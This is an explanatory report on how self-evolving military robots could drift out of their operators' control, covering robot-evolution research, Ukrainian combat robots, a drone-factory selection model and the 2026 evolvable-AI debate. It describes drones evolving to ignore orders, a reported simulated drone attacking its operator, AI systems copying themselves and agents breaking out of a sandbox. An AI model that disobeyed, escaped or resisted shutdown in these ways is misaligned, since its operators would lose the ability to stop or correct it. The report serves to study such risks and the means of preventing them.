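# Keeping self-evolving military robots under their operators' control

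## What a self-evolving military robot is, and what exists today

A self-evolving military robot is a machine that works for an armed force and belongs to a population whose bodies or control programs evolve with little or no human choice at each step. The idea combines evolutionary robotics, a field in which researchers evolve robot designs in computer simulations and occasionally build the best ones, with the armed ground and air robots now used in Ukraine. No military is publicly known to have combined the two, so any account of how operators (the people and institutions with lawful authority to command and stop such a force) could keep control of it has to draw on related cases.

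### Copying, variation and unequal reproduction

A population evolves when its members leave copies, the copies differ slightly in ways that later copies inherit, and some variants leave more copies than others. Its make-up then changes, whether or not anybody wants it to.

*Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) borrows two terms from biology to describe robots. The genotype is a robot's digital specification, its equivalent of DNA, and the phenotype is the working robot built from that specification. Reproduction takes two steps. Software first writes a new genotype, either by randomly changing one parent's genotype (mutation) or by mixing the genotypes of two parents (recombination). A factory then builds the robot that the new genotype specifies. Building is the hard step, because when Eiben and colleagues wrote, no 3D printer could make a complete robot with processor,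 battery, sensors and motors.

Engineers and biologists use the word "fitness" differently. Engineers mean a score they give each design, such as the distance it walks, while biologists mean the number of descendants. Here, fitness means how many descendants a variant leaves, whatever its designers wanted, because that is the sense that matters for control. The two measures agree only as long as the score alone decides which designs the system copies. Even the score is hard to predict for a robot. *Real-World Robot Evolution* points out that it depends on behaviour, which results from the body, program and surroundings together.

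In a hypothetical example, a factory builds 1,000 drones a cycle and sends them into combat. For the next cycle, it copies the designs of the drones that return, with small changes. The genotype is the design file, which might specify the wing shape, the radio band and the settings of the control program. The factory does all the copying, and no engineer chooses which designs to copy. People wrote the rule for copying, but combat determines which drones return. The example therefore falls somewhere between a breeder setting, where people choose which variants to copy, and an ecosystem setting, where copying depends on survival in the open.

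Suppose 950 of the drones share an old design and 40% of those come back, while 50 carry a variant and 60% of those come back. The factory then has 380 old designs and 30 variant ones from which to fill 1,000 places. Each returning drone leaves about 2.4 descendants, and the variant goes from 50 drones to about 73. In general, if $p_t$ is the variant's share of the fleet in cycle $t$, and $r_v$ and $r_o$ are the return rates of the variant and the old design, then

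$$p_{t+1}=\frac{p_t\,r_v}{p_t\,r_v+(1-p_t)\,r_o}$$

which amounts to multiplying the variant's odds by $r_v/r_o$ every cycle, here by 1.5. Leaving aside luck and fresh mutations, the variant is in the majority after eight cycles and makes up about 96% of the fleet after fifteen. The sum comes out the same whether the variant returns more often because it dodges better or because it turns for home early.

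### Learning, self-modification and exact copying

When a drone learns in flight to hold steady in a crosswind, its population has not evolved, because what it learned is lost with the drone. The borderline case is a factory that copies a returning drone's learned program into the next batch. Later drones then inherit the improvement, and all three conditions hold. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, as opposed to Darwinian evolution, in which selection works only on what individuals were born with. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares the two in a mathematical model. In the Darwinian population, the best behavior spreads only as the individuals who already have it multiply, which can take arbitrarily long if they start out rare. (In the drone factory, a variant that begins as one drone in 1,000 needs eighteen cycles to reach a majority,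 not eight, and has a 40% chance of not surviving its first flight.) With inherited learning, the population no longer depends on those initial individuals being common enough or surviving.

Self-modification is a single machine rewriting its own program or swapping its own parts. This isn't evolution, which requires a population, but it can easily become evolution. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a software system that Lo and Zhao cite, AI agents alter their own code, test the altered versions and keep the successful ones as the starting point for later generations. This is evolution in the full sense, except that the variation is deliberate rather than blind. Lo and Zhao call it agent-directed evolution. In their model, it adapts fastest of the three kinds, provided learning works well enough. They proved this for a simple world with two possible actions and two possible states of the environment,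 and nobody has measured it in robots.

A machine that replicates itself exactly does not evolve, however many copies it makes, because selection has no differences to act on. The case is less clear when the copying is meant to be exact but may not be. If an error gets into a design file, the damaged file still produces a working drone, and later copies carry the same error, then evolution has begun without anyone deciding to start it. How far it goes depends on how often such errors occur and how many a drone can have and still work.

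### Physical robot evolution since 2000

GOLEM (Genetically Organized Lifelike Electro Mechanics) was, as far as its makers knew, the first system to connect artificial evolution to an automatic building machine. In *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, Lipson and Pollack (2000) started with 200 empty machines and let a computer add, change and remove bars, motors and artificial neurons at random. The computer scored each machine by how far its centre of mass travelled in a fixed time. A run lasted 300 to 600 generations, or about 100,000 simulated trials, and usually nothing moved for the first several tens of generations. By the time they published, the researchers had sent three winners to a 3D printer.

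Body and controller both evolved, but only in simulation. Lipson and Pollack defined the simulated world, chose which machines to build and snapped in the motors. The real machines crawled the same way as the virtual ones, but not always as far. One covered 85.1 cm in simulation and 23.4 cm on the floor (corrected for its smaller scale), because its limbs slipped. Roboticists call this kind of shortfall the reality gap. GOLEM's machines also had no sensors, so they could not react to anything. Lipson and Pollack acknowledge partial funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

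The Molecubes of 2005, by contrast, could reproduce physically but did not evolve. *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005) presented a robot made of swivelling cubes that could assemble a copy of itself from spare cubes. Eiben and colleagues note that the robot had no genetic encoding and that its replica was identical. The robots were also not very independent. The Engineer, a British trade magazine, reported that they drew their power from contacts in the table and that the experimenters had to supply them with fresh cubes.

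Selection among real machines has happened on a tiny scale. John Long's team used a swimming robot called Tadro to study why early fish evolved backbones. According to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (Winfield, 2024), the experiment ran for ten generations with a population of three, and the genome was two numbers that set the length and flexibility of the tail. The team made every tail by hand from gelatine.

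The Robot Baby Project of 2016 combined genetic encoding with physical reproduction. Its robots had genotypes but no sensors, and they lived in a shared arena where their offspring joined them after "birth". The project demonstrated reproduction, but Eiben and colleagues do not claim that it involved a long course of selection. In their list of landmarks, hands-free construction first appears in the next entry, the Autonomous Robot Evolution project, a collaboration of British and Dutch universities that they date from 2019.

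That project came closest to a working robot factory. *Practical hardware for evolvable robots* (Angus, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) describes how it ran. A body plan evolved in simulation, and a 3D printer made a plastic skeleton from it. A robot arm clipped in a "head" with the processor and battery, pulled the skeleton off the printer, attached ready-made wheels, joints and sensors, and plugged in their cables. The finished robot received its control program by radio. People designed and made the ready-made parts, which limited what could evolve, but no one had to touch a robot between the digital file and the finished machine.

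The attempt did not work very well, though its failures may be the most useful thing about it. Many of the bodies that evolved in simulation were impossible to assemble or would have overloaded their own power supply. The team added software to filter out or repair these designs, but found that the filtering reduced the population's diversity and hampered the search. Most of the variation that the hardware did allow would not have helped in the target environment. Angus and colleagues say they are offering lessons from the attempt, not a system for others to copy.

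### The field in 2025 and 2026

The machines have become far more capable since then, but the division of labour has hardly changed. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch*, evolved robots that grip, turn and lift objects, with up to five limbs and 25 joints and no requirement to resemble a hand. The genotype is a point in an abstract space, learned by a neural network, where similar bodies lie close together. For each candidate body, a controller learns its task from scratch in thousands of parallel simulations, and the search uses the score after training to find better bodies. The next generation inherits the body plan but not the learned skill. One winner, a two-fingered machine, turned unfamiliar real objects at 1.39 radians a second on average, nearly twice the speed of the best earlier design from automatic search.

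All of the evolution took place in simulation. The researchers printed and assembled only the winners, using one kind of plastic and purchased motors, and the robots stayed bolted in place. Guo and colleagues say that without simulation, evolution is still prohibitively expensive for all but the simplest robots. *Reconfigurable legged metamachines* (2025) reports that an automatic design program found new kinds of agile walking robot made from self-contained legs, which people then bolted together. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists hardware evolution as a longer-term target outside its current experiments.

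Control programs are much easier to evolve than bodies, because copying a program costs almost nothing and needs no factory. Since around 2000, researchers have run evolution on groups of real robots, with the controllers evolving on the robots themselves while the bodies stay fixed. The review *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (2017) describes a shift in this work from designing single behaviours towards cooperation in larger, swarm-like groups. It also discusses future robots whose replacements could be 3D-printed, which would let the population take more risks. Because software is cheaper to evolve than bodies, the most likely first version of an evolving force, if a military ever fields one, is a fleet of standard machines with evolving software. No experiment has tested this inference directly.

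*Self-evolving Embodied AI* (Feng, Wang and Zhu, 2026) uses "self-evolving" in another sense, for a single agent that changes the system producing its behaviour. An ordinary learning robot changes only its behaviour. The paper's ideal agent rewrites its memory, its tasks, its predictions about the world, its representation of its body and the design of its model. It also alters its physical body when software changes are not enough. In each round, it looks for the software and hardware changes it expects to give the best performance for their cost, within a risk limit and a list of safe hardware configurations. A verifier checks the result before it takes effect. This report calls that self-modification, because the definition involves no copying or competition between variants. It would become evolution if many such agents passed on their changes and some lineages displaced others.

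Feng, Wang and Zhu call the scheme a vision and say that no system has closed the loop across software and hardware. Among the software parts, agents that edit their own memory and models that predict an environment are fairly well advanced, while agents that redesign their own model are the least mature. The hardware examples rearrange themselves within a design that people fixed beforehand, such as M4, a robot whose limbs serve as wheels, legs, hands or thrusters, and FlexiFly, a drone that attaches different sensors under software guidance. They consider a machine that invents a new kind of body for itself largely unrealised. They describe drones as a natural testbed, but add that existing drone studies often assume a fixed body or stay in simulation.

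### Armed robots now in use

Ukraine has the most experience with robots in combat. The Ukrainian military's ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to defence ministry figures in the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The vast majority were supply runs, but robots have also been used to attack and hold positions. Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko (2026), in *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, report that in the summer of 2025 a unit of the Third Separate Assault Brigade took a Russian position and two prisoners using only ground robots and drones, while the pilot sat miles behind the front. The brigade says this had never happened before, which is hard to check. Ukrainian officers also say that a single robot with a machine gun held a position for 45 days, with maintenance every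 two days.

The evidence for the largest robot assault in public accounts is weaker. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) reports Russian claims that 28 ground robots with grenade launchers or explosive charges attacked near Lyman in late October and that Russian drones destroyed them. Ukraine's command had not confirmed the number or the outcome.

People steer most of these machines, but some operate on their own at times. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) reports that a ground robot drove nearly 20 km without an operator's intervention, along a route that soldiers had scanned with a laser beforehand. Autonomy has gone further in the air. The Independent (Uganda)'s *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026), a reprint of a TIME cover story, reports that some Ukrainian quadcopters can attack soldiers with no human in the loop once communications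 fail.

The same article covers the most prominent American effort, the humanoid Phantom MK-1. Its maker, the San Francisco company Foundation, has research contracts worth $24 million with the US Army, Navy and Air Force. In February 2026 it sent two Phantoms to Ukraine, initially to support reconnaissance. The company is preparing the robot for possible combat use and says it intends to have a human approve any use of force.

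None of these robots is known to evolve in the field. They drive, shoot, navigate and in some cases pick targets, but no public account describes them passing on changes that spread through a fleet because the robots carrying them survived. A secret programme could exist.

Ukraine's way of buying military equipment loosely resembles selection. Units earn points for each successful ground-robot mission and spend them on equipment in an online marketplace, so success on the battlefield influences what the army buys. But a unit can spend the points it earned with one robot on a quite different machine, and human engineers make every change to every design.

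### Why a military would want adaptation

The front in Ukraine changes too fast for ordinary procurement to keep up, because each side's methods become less effective as the other adapts. Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*, describes how soldiers first used cheap commercial drones for reconnaissance and then fitted them with explosives. By late 2023 drones had made it extremely dangerous to drive near the front, so Ukrainian forces turned to ground robots to move supplies. Russia's growing use of fibre-optic drones then extended the danger zone deep into the Ukrainian rear, which made ground robots even more valuable.

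Jamming and lost communications are a reason to want autonomy, because a drone that cannot hear its pilot has to manage alone or fail. They are not enough reason to want evolution, since a fixed program can also fly without a pilot. The argument for evolution is that the enemy keeps changing what works, and selection can find an answer before engineers understand the problem. Suppose the enemy jams the radio band used by 950 drones in a fleet of 1,000, and their return rate drops from 40% to 10%. The other 50 happen to use a different band and still return at 40%. The ratio of these drones to the rest then quadruples each cycle, so after three cycles they make up 77% of the fleet, without anyone having to work out that jamming was the cause.

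But an engineer who worked out the cause of the losses could switch the whole fleet in one cycle. Evolution is useful only where the cause is obscure, or where so many small causes interact that no one can untangle them in time. It is also wasteful, because it finds good variants by building many bad ones. That waste is close to prohibitive for a laboratory, which is why the research stays in simulation. An army at war already bears much of it. According to the TIME story, Ukraine launches up to 9,000 drones a day, and at that rate GOLEM's 100,000 trials would take about eleven days.

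The comparison makes the idea look somewhat better than it is. Those 9,000 drones are of many makes with no common genotype, and attack drones that explode on their targets never return, so a factory that copied only the survivors would learn nothing from the ones that hit. For drones that are meant to come home, though, return has one practical advantage as a test of success, which is that the factory can record it without a radio link.

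## How an evolving force could come to act against its operators

A factory that copies every drone that comes back is selecting for coming back, and some orders make that less likely. Suppose the operators send their 1,000 drones into areas with strong air defences. Drones that obey return 70% of the time. A few carry a heritable quirk that makes them ignore the order and stay outside, and these return 77% of the time. Dividing 77 by 70 gives 1.1, so the odds of disobedience rise by a factor of 1.1 each cycle. If 1% of the fleet has the quirk at the start, the odds are 1 to 99, and they reach evens after $n$ cycles, where

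$$\frac{1}{99}\times 1.1^{\,n}=1,\qquad n=\frac{\ln 99}{\ln 1.1}\approx 48$$

At one cycle a day, disobedient drones would outnumber obedient ones after about seven weeks.

The drones in this example disobey without intending to. The quirk might be a weak radio receiver that misses some orders, or a setting that gives a radar warning more weight than a command. The factory records the share of drones that return, which rises from 70% to 73.5% by the time half the fleet is disobedient, so anyone who judged the fleet by its losses would think it was improving.

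Luck matters mainly while few drones carry a quirk. If the factory divides its places as evenly as possible among the returning drones, a quirk that begins in one drone dies out about 70% of the time, while one that begins in ten drones dies out about 3% of the time. All these results come from a model with invented return rates, and nobody has measured such rates in a real fleet.

The example is one case of a more general argument, which has four premises:

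1. The robots differ in heritable ways, and some of the differences affect whether they obey.
2. Something other than obedience affects which variants spread.
3. The operators do not correct this in time.
4. The force that results can resist them.

If all four hold, the operators lose control, meaning that they can no longer prevent, interrupt or contain what the force does in the time available. An overthrow, in which the force itself displaces or coerces its operators, would take a good deal more. (A coup by people who use robots is a different problem.)

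### Heritable differences in obedience

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes an influential version of this argument for AI in general. It starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, which are essentially heritable variation and unequal reproduction. These conditions don't require DNA, and neither does the Price equation, a general mathematical description of how a trait spreads. The drone factory's formula is a simple case of that equation. With the numbers above, the fleet gains one disobedient drone in the first cycle and about 24 a cycle near the halfway mark, which is why the trait looks harmless for so long.

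A military could withhold the variation that evolution needs. Armies like interchangeable equipment, and digital files copy almost perfectly. In *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply to Hendrycks, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich complain that he leaves open whether mutations in AI would be copying errors or deliberate changes by designers, and whether they would be small or large. They also point out that most computer viruses spread without mutating. Even a military that wanted its drones to adapt could let the wings and radio band vary while freezing the code that handles orders.

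Freezing the order-handling code would not guarantee obedience, because obedience also depends on the drone's body. A new wing that drains the battery faster could trigger the program's low-power rule and send the drone home before it attacks. A new antenna could lose the signal at low altitude. In both cases the drone disobeys and its copies inherit the fault, even though the order-handling code is unchanged. Heritable disobedience is therefore hard to exclude from a force that evolves, though it is avoidable in one that doesn't.

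### Selection for something other than obedience

Hendrycks expects competition among corporations and militaries to determine which AI systems spread. An AI agent instructed "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one instructed "never break the law", so it does better on average, and rivals copy it. He applies the same reasoning to shutdown. A system so entangled in daily operations that switching it off would disrupt them is more likely to remain in use than one that is easy to switch off, whether or not it wants to survive. He calls such traits selfish, but he is describing behaviour, not motive. A lion that kills another male's cubs leaves more cubs of its own without understanding why. Hendrycks supports his case with arguments, analogies and invented scenarios, but offers no experiment in which selection made an AI system selfish.

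Eiben and colleagues describe a related danger in robots that they call maladaptation risk. Selection for a task favours whatever gets the task done, including features that harm people. Their examples are robots that take houses apart for the stones, cut up car tyres for the rubber or, in the extreme case, injure people who get in the way. In these examples the designers have chosen the task they want, and the damage is a side effect. The drone factory also rewards the wrong thing, because its operators want successful attacks but it copies the drones that return.

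Boudry and Friederich think that arguments like Hendrycks's conflate two meanings of natural selection. Dog breeding satisfies Lewontin's conditions just as well as life in the wild does, yet breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs, partly by killing the ones that attacked people or keeping them from breeding. Blind selection, in which no intelligent agent does the choosing, can be expected to produce selfishness, but the results of domestication depend on what the breeders want. AI systems, they say, are still domesticated in the sense that people control their reproduction. GPT-4, for example, did not bring about GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild.

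This argument is a good answer to the claim that selection by itself breeds disobedience. It helps the drone factory's operators much less, because their own copying rule rewards disobedience. Boudry and Friederich also write that if an armed force selected AI systems for lethality, the systems would still count as domesticated, since people would control their reproduction, but that would not make them safe. They compare such systems to the American Bully XL, a dog bred for aggression that sometimes endangers its owner.

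### Whether operators would correct it in time

In 2015 the Cambridge roboticist Fumiya Iida wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Is it dangerous to have robots evolving by themselves?* that robots that evolve by themselves will always stay "within our expected boundaries and control", because engineers build technology up piece by piece and understand how it works. His team had built a "mother" robot that assembled small crawling robots, each made of one to five plastic cubes with a motor inside. The system tested them and based each new generation on the best designs. The fittest robots in the last generation did their crawling task twice as fast as the fittest in the first.

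The experiment supports this for its own robots, which could not reproduce and could do little except crawl, but it cannot justify the word "always". Iida himself saw no reason why the offspring could not one day become mothers, and he valued the method because it produced designs a human engineer might not have built.

Eiben and colleagues call this approach second-order engineering, in which people design an evolutionary system that in turn designs the robot. This gives people less influence over the result, because the process is random and evolution often puts existing features to new uses. It also makes safety work harder, because engineers have to consider how the population might evolve in later generations as well as what today's robots do.

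Arithmetic gives a better reason for optimism than Iida's assurance. An advantage of 1.1 is small, and it would disappear if the factory threw out one in eleven of the disobedient drones that came back. Forty-eight cycles is also a long time for operators not to notice that the attacks they ordered are not happening. Where disobedience is easy to see, this is the weakest of the four premises. It is more believable where disobedience looks like bad luck, for instance when a drone out of radio contact turns for home and its log shows no target found, or where the operators see the problem but need every drone they have.

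Weapons testing is supposed to catch systems that would act against their operators. *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (Wood, 2023) defends such testing using the example of a reported simulation that never took place. On 1 June 2023 the Guardian reported that an AI drone had "killed" its operator in a US Air Force simulation. According to Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the service's chief of AI test and operations, the drone scored points by destroying air-defence sites, and it attacked its operator because the operator could veto its attacks. When its instructions ruled that out, it attacked the control tower that the operator used to override it. The Air Force denied running the simulation. Hamilton then said he had meant a thought experiment, adding "We've never run that experiment", though he considered the outcome plausible.

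The story is therefore no evidence that a drone has ever attacked its operator, even in simulation. The thought experiment involves a single drone and no evolution, but it has the same flaw as the factory's copying rule, since the drone earns points for destroying targets and none for obeying a veto. Wood argues that a real simulation with this result would have been a success for testing, because the drone would have failed the Pentagon's review and the engineers would have gone back to work. He worries more that developers would learn to hide bad test results if every one caused public outrage.

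Wood's argument about testing is convincing for a weapon that doesn't change after passing its review, but an evolving fleet keeps changing. If the drones pass their review in cycle 0, then by cycle 48 half of them carry a trait that only 1% had during the tests, and later mutations may have added traits that nobody has tested. Testing would have to be repeated on new generations to give the protection Wood has in mind.

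### Whether the force could resist

The drones in the example cannot resist anyone. They come home after each mission, and they have descendants only because their operators' factory builds them. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* makes the same objection to predictions that computers will displace humans. It recalls a meeting at which the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy argued that computers would evolve to succeed us, and answers that this cannot happen unless computers learn to replicate themselves without human help and continually get better at it. No robot is close to replicating its own body without human help.

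However, resistance does not have to go as far as independence, and much depends on the quirk. Drones with a weak receiver miss the order to attack and may also miss the order to land, whereas drones that give too much weight to radar warnings avoid air defences but still land when told to. Only the first kind would be hard to stop, but both would produce the same 77% in the factory's records.

Operators may also depend on the force too much to shut it down. Hendrycks's point about systems that are painful to switch off applies fairly strongly to an army that holds its front with drones. Its commanders could close the factory at any time, but they might lose the war by doing so.

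Eiben and colleagues argue that because robots have bodies, they could do serious harm with only animal-level intelligence. They compare such robots to ants and wasps, whose power comes from numbers and cooperation, and they think a harmful scenario with evolving robots is easier to believe than one with a superintelligent machine. This is an analogy, not a finding about robots, but it seems fair for armed robots in particular, because a machine that carries a weapon needs very little judgement to do damage.

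They name two further risks. Multiplication risk is that robots reproduce so fast that they exhaust space, energy or raw materials, as a locust plague strips crops even though no single locust is dangerous. Domination risk is that robots become better than people at thinking, physical work or staying calm, and come to arrange people's lives, perhaps kindly, the way a parent restricts where a child may go. For a military force with a single factory, multiplication looks the least pressing of their three risks, because the operators decide how many robots to build. It would become serious if robots could build robots in the field. Domination would probably show up as staff officers no longer questioning the fleet's suggestions, and it could happen without any robot disobeying.

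Selection for returning home can plausibly produce a fleet that avoids danger, misses orders and is hard to stop. This doesn't show that the fleet would overthrow its operators, because coercing them would require abilities and a source of supply that nothing in the example selects for.

### The 2026 exchange on evolvable AI

The fullest recent debate about these premises is about AI in general, and mostly about software. It began in April 2026, when the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels published *Evolvable AI* in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution, and they think such systems may emerge soon.

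Müller and colleagues, who drew the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings, say that human control erodes in an ecosystem setting, and that selfish replication there reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. They can point to experiments here, such as Tierra, in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Parasites appeared, followed by parasites of the parasites, although the programs stayed inside their computer.

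They do not regard breeding as safe either. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, gives two reasons. One is that when control over reproduction is imperfect, selection most strongly favours whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The other is that farmers bred animals for traits that did not affect human control over them, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, and superior cognition is what keeps humans in charge of animals. An evolved system would not have to be cleverer than its victims, since the rabies virus has no brain and still manipulates mammals. These analogies come from biology, and nobody has shown how well they apply to AI.

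Boudry answered in a letter to PNAS whose title describes evolvable AI as "domesticated, not feral". His essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which also appeared in Quillette in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, gives the longer argument. He agrees that blind selection on AI would be dangerous but denies that it is near. Müller and colleagues had cited the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of self-modifying coding agents, as a step towards the ecosystem setting. Boudry replies that its agents reproduce according to their scores on coding tests that people chose. On intelligence, he adds that chess programs have grown far stronger than any grandmaster over several decades without becoming harder to control.

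Müller and colleagues also objected that control is no longer centralized once anyone can download and modify a model, and that some of those people will select for offensive capability. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers produced the medieval crop varieties without a common plan, and dog breeders pursued many different goals. When a bad actor breeds a harmful AI, the harm comes from that person's intentions, not from blind evolution. He thinks today's models produce deceptive text because they learned from human writing. For natural selection to produce deception, deceptive systems would have to out-reproduce honest ones over many generations, but AI companies keep retraining their models to remove deception.

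He concedes that if AI did start reproducing in the wild, it would be very hard to eradicate, because each failed attempt would favour the strains that survived it. But he expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without catastrophe.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They also defend the claim that breeding can fail. As AI systems grow more complex, developers can judge them only "phenotypically", by what they do under test, and such tests are bad at finding rare catastrophic failures. A trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes this problem worse. The paper also cites two preprints on self-copying. In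 one, AI systems replicated themselves without being explicitly prompted, and in the other, language models broke into other machines and copied themselves there. Müller and colleagues say this self-copying is not yet a result of evolution but provides a route to the ecosystem setting.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that the precautionary principle ignores the harm of doing without a technology, and gives nuclear power as an example of how caution can cause deaths. He points out that dog breeders, too, judged only by behaviour and appearance for thousands of years, without knowing the genetics. He also denies that AI systems have goals in the sense that evolved creatures do. Even so, he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. A commenter on his essay brings up the recent incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox and into the AI company Hugging Face.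 People had trained and selected those agents, which suggests that loss of control doesn't require blind evolution.

By the end, the two sides agreed that uncontrolled replication of AI would be dangerous, but disagreed about how close it is and how far breeders can trust what they breed. On the question of trust, Müller and colleagues have the stronger argument about military robots. A chess program can only output moves, so making it stronger gives it no new way to defy anyone, but a drone can always fly off in the wrong direction. Dog breeders also lived with their animals and saw how they behaved, while a drone's operators may not see anything it does once it is out of radio range. The evidence about self-copying matters less for machines that need a factory, but it would matter a great deal for a fleet of standard drones that could pass evolving software to one another.

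In a further letter to PNAS, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) accept the two settings but say that regulators need to be able to tell when a system has become evolvable enough to require special controls. They would check five properties: whether the system can make copies or new instances of itself, whether changes persist and are passed on, whether it has some means of producing variation, whether anything selects among the variants, and what access it has to the outside world. Developers would keep records of descent for prompts, memories, tools and model versions. Rana and Singh would also prohibit some actions, such as an agent renting its own cloud computers or deploying itself without supervision.

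Rana and Singh would judge a system mainly by whether it can become a lineage, not by how capable it is. That suits the drone factory well, since none of its drones is especially capable. They call for measurable thresholds, but the ones they propose are mostly yes-or-no rules. For a fleet, the obvious measure would be the return rate of disobedient drones divided by that of obedient ones, because disobedience spreads when this ratio is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1.

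### Which setting a wartime force would be in

An automated version of the drone factory would have all five properties. It would make new drones and pass changes on through the design files. Each batch would contain small variations, combat would select among them, and the drones would operate in the open. Today's Ukrainian drones don't have all five properties because human engineers make the changes.

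Whether the factory is a breeder or an ecosystem depends on the definition. Boudry and Friederich ask who controls reproduction, and by that test the fleet is fully domesticated, because the operators own the factory and can turn it off. For Müller and colleagues, a breeder must also set the criteria for success. The operators have largely left those to combat, so by this definition the factory is closer to an ecosystem.

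That leaves much of the choice to the enemy. Air-defence crews shoot down the drones that fly over them, and so remove the obedient ones. They aren't trying to breed disobedience, but they could do so by working out the factory's rule and holding their fire whenever a drone turned away early. If every one of those drones then got home, the growth factor would rise from 77/70 to 100/70, and disobedience would take over half the fleet in about 13 cycles instead of 48. Boudry is right that selection by a hostile human is not blind evolution, but that is no reassurance in a war, where the enemy would be doing the selecting. No source describes an enemy doing this, and it would require good intelligence about the factory.

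In peacetime the same force could easily fit the breeder setting. Judges could watch every flight in an exercise, score each drone on whether it carried out its orders, and breed the next batch only from the high scorers. War makes each of these steps harder. Jamming hides what the drones did, the front changes before the judges finish, and a commander who needs more drones by tomorrow will want copies of whatever came back today. If units started printing their own replacements near the front, operators would begin to lose control over reproduction too.

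A wartime force would therefore probably start out under breeders and drift towards the ecosystem setting without anyone deciding to give up control. How far it drifted would depend largely on what information reached the factory. The factory can count the drones on its landing strip, but to reward obedience it would also need information about what each one did on the other side of the front.

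## Controlling reproduction

Every new drone in the running example comes from one factory, so the operators can stop the fleet from evolving by closing that factory. After that, no existing quirk can spread to new drones and no new quirk can arise through copying. But the drones already in service keep operating as before, including the ones that ignore orders.

Suppose the operators close the factory in the 48th cycle, when about half of the 1,000 drones stay out of defended areas whatever their orders. If the fleet keeps flying the same missions, 70% of the obedient drones and 77% of the disobedient ones return from each mission. About 84 obedient and 135 disobedient drones remain after five missions, and about 14 and 37 after ten. The disobedient share rises from 50% to 72% over the ten missions because the air defences keep shooting at the drones that obey. If the operators ground the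 fleet instead, all 1,000 drones stay in working order, and the operators need a separate mechanism to switch them off.

### Runaway evolution and the kill switch

In *Evolution of Things*, Eiben, Ferreira and colleagues (2011) proposed moving evolution out of the computer and into physical objects. In their scheme, each individual reproduces in its own time, without a central program deciding which ones do, so the population can grow or shrink without anyone planning it. Fixing the size of a simulated population is trivial, but they expected it to be hard to keep a population of robots or bacteria from dying out or growing out of control.

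They use the term "runaway evolution" for uncontrolled population growth, possibly accompanied by new and unwanted features. (Biologists use "runaway" differently, for a kind of sexual selection that exaggerates useless traits.) Researchers could run such experiments in sealed laboratories, like those used for dangerous germs. But isolation would rule out uses that depend on being out in the world, such as robot companions or organisms that eat waste. Eiben and colleagues wrote in 2011 that these uses require a kill switch, which guarantees that human supervisors can shut the system down whenever they think it necessary. Military robots belong in this group because they have to operate outside the laboratory.

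The 2011 paper states the requirement but gives no mechanism for meeting it. It also calls for a "freeze switch", which would stop further evolution once the population had the properties its designers wanted, without killing the system. Closing the drone factory is closer to a freeze switch, because the fleet survives, but later papers call this kind of shutdown a kill switch. An official who promises that an evolving force has a kill switch may therefore mean only that production can be stopped, which would leave the existing fleet intact.

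### The EvoSphere design

A mechanism appears in Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, a 2019 conference paper by a space engineer and a pioneer of robot evolution. It describes EvoSphere, Eiben's plan for a whole ecosystem of robots that evolve in the physical world. A robot's life in EvoSphere goes as follows:

1. Software combines the genotypes of parent robots into a new genotype. The operators place no limit on this step.
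2. The birth clinic, the only place that can build robots, makes a body from the new genotype.
3. In the nursery, the young robot learns to control the body it has.
4. Robots that pass move to the arena, where the ones that perform their intended function become the next parents.

The operators keep control at the second step. Robots can generate any number of new genotypes, but a body plan has no physical effect until the clinic builds it. If the operators shut the clinic, reproduction and evolution both stop, while robots already built continue to operate.

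A single production centre has uses besides the shutdown. In their 2021 paper, Eiben and colleagues point out that it lets operators track how many robots exist and limit how many the centre makes in a day. Staff could also inspect a new genotype before building a robot from it, and destroy the genotype if it fails a safety test. This takes much less effort than catching a robot that has already left the centre.

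The Autonomous Robot Evolution project showed that machines can do most of the work of such a clinic, but nobody has run the full EvoSphere loop or tested its shutdown against robots that had evolved for many generations. The case for the shutdown therefore rests on reasoning about its design. Eiben and colleagues describe a "Jurassic Park scenario", in which robots find a way to reproduce outside the centre, and call it conceivable but very unlikely. They also worry that people might grow too fond of the robots to shut the centre down, especially if big eyes or endearing movements helped robots leave more descendants. In an army, a shortage of drones seems a more likely reason for not shutting it down.

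### Growth with and without a factory

Ellery and Eiben classify robot production by where it happens and by whether the copies vary:

| | Centralised production | Distributed production |
|---|---|---|
| **Identical copies** | Conventional factory | Self-replicators that do not evolve |
| **Varied copies** | EvoSphere | Self-replicators that evolve |

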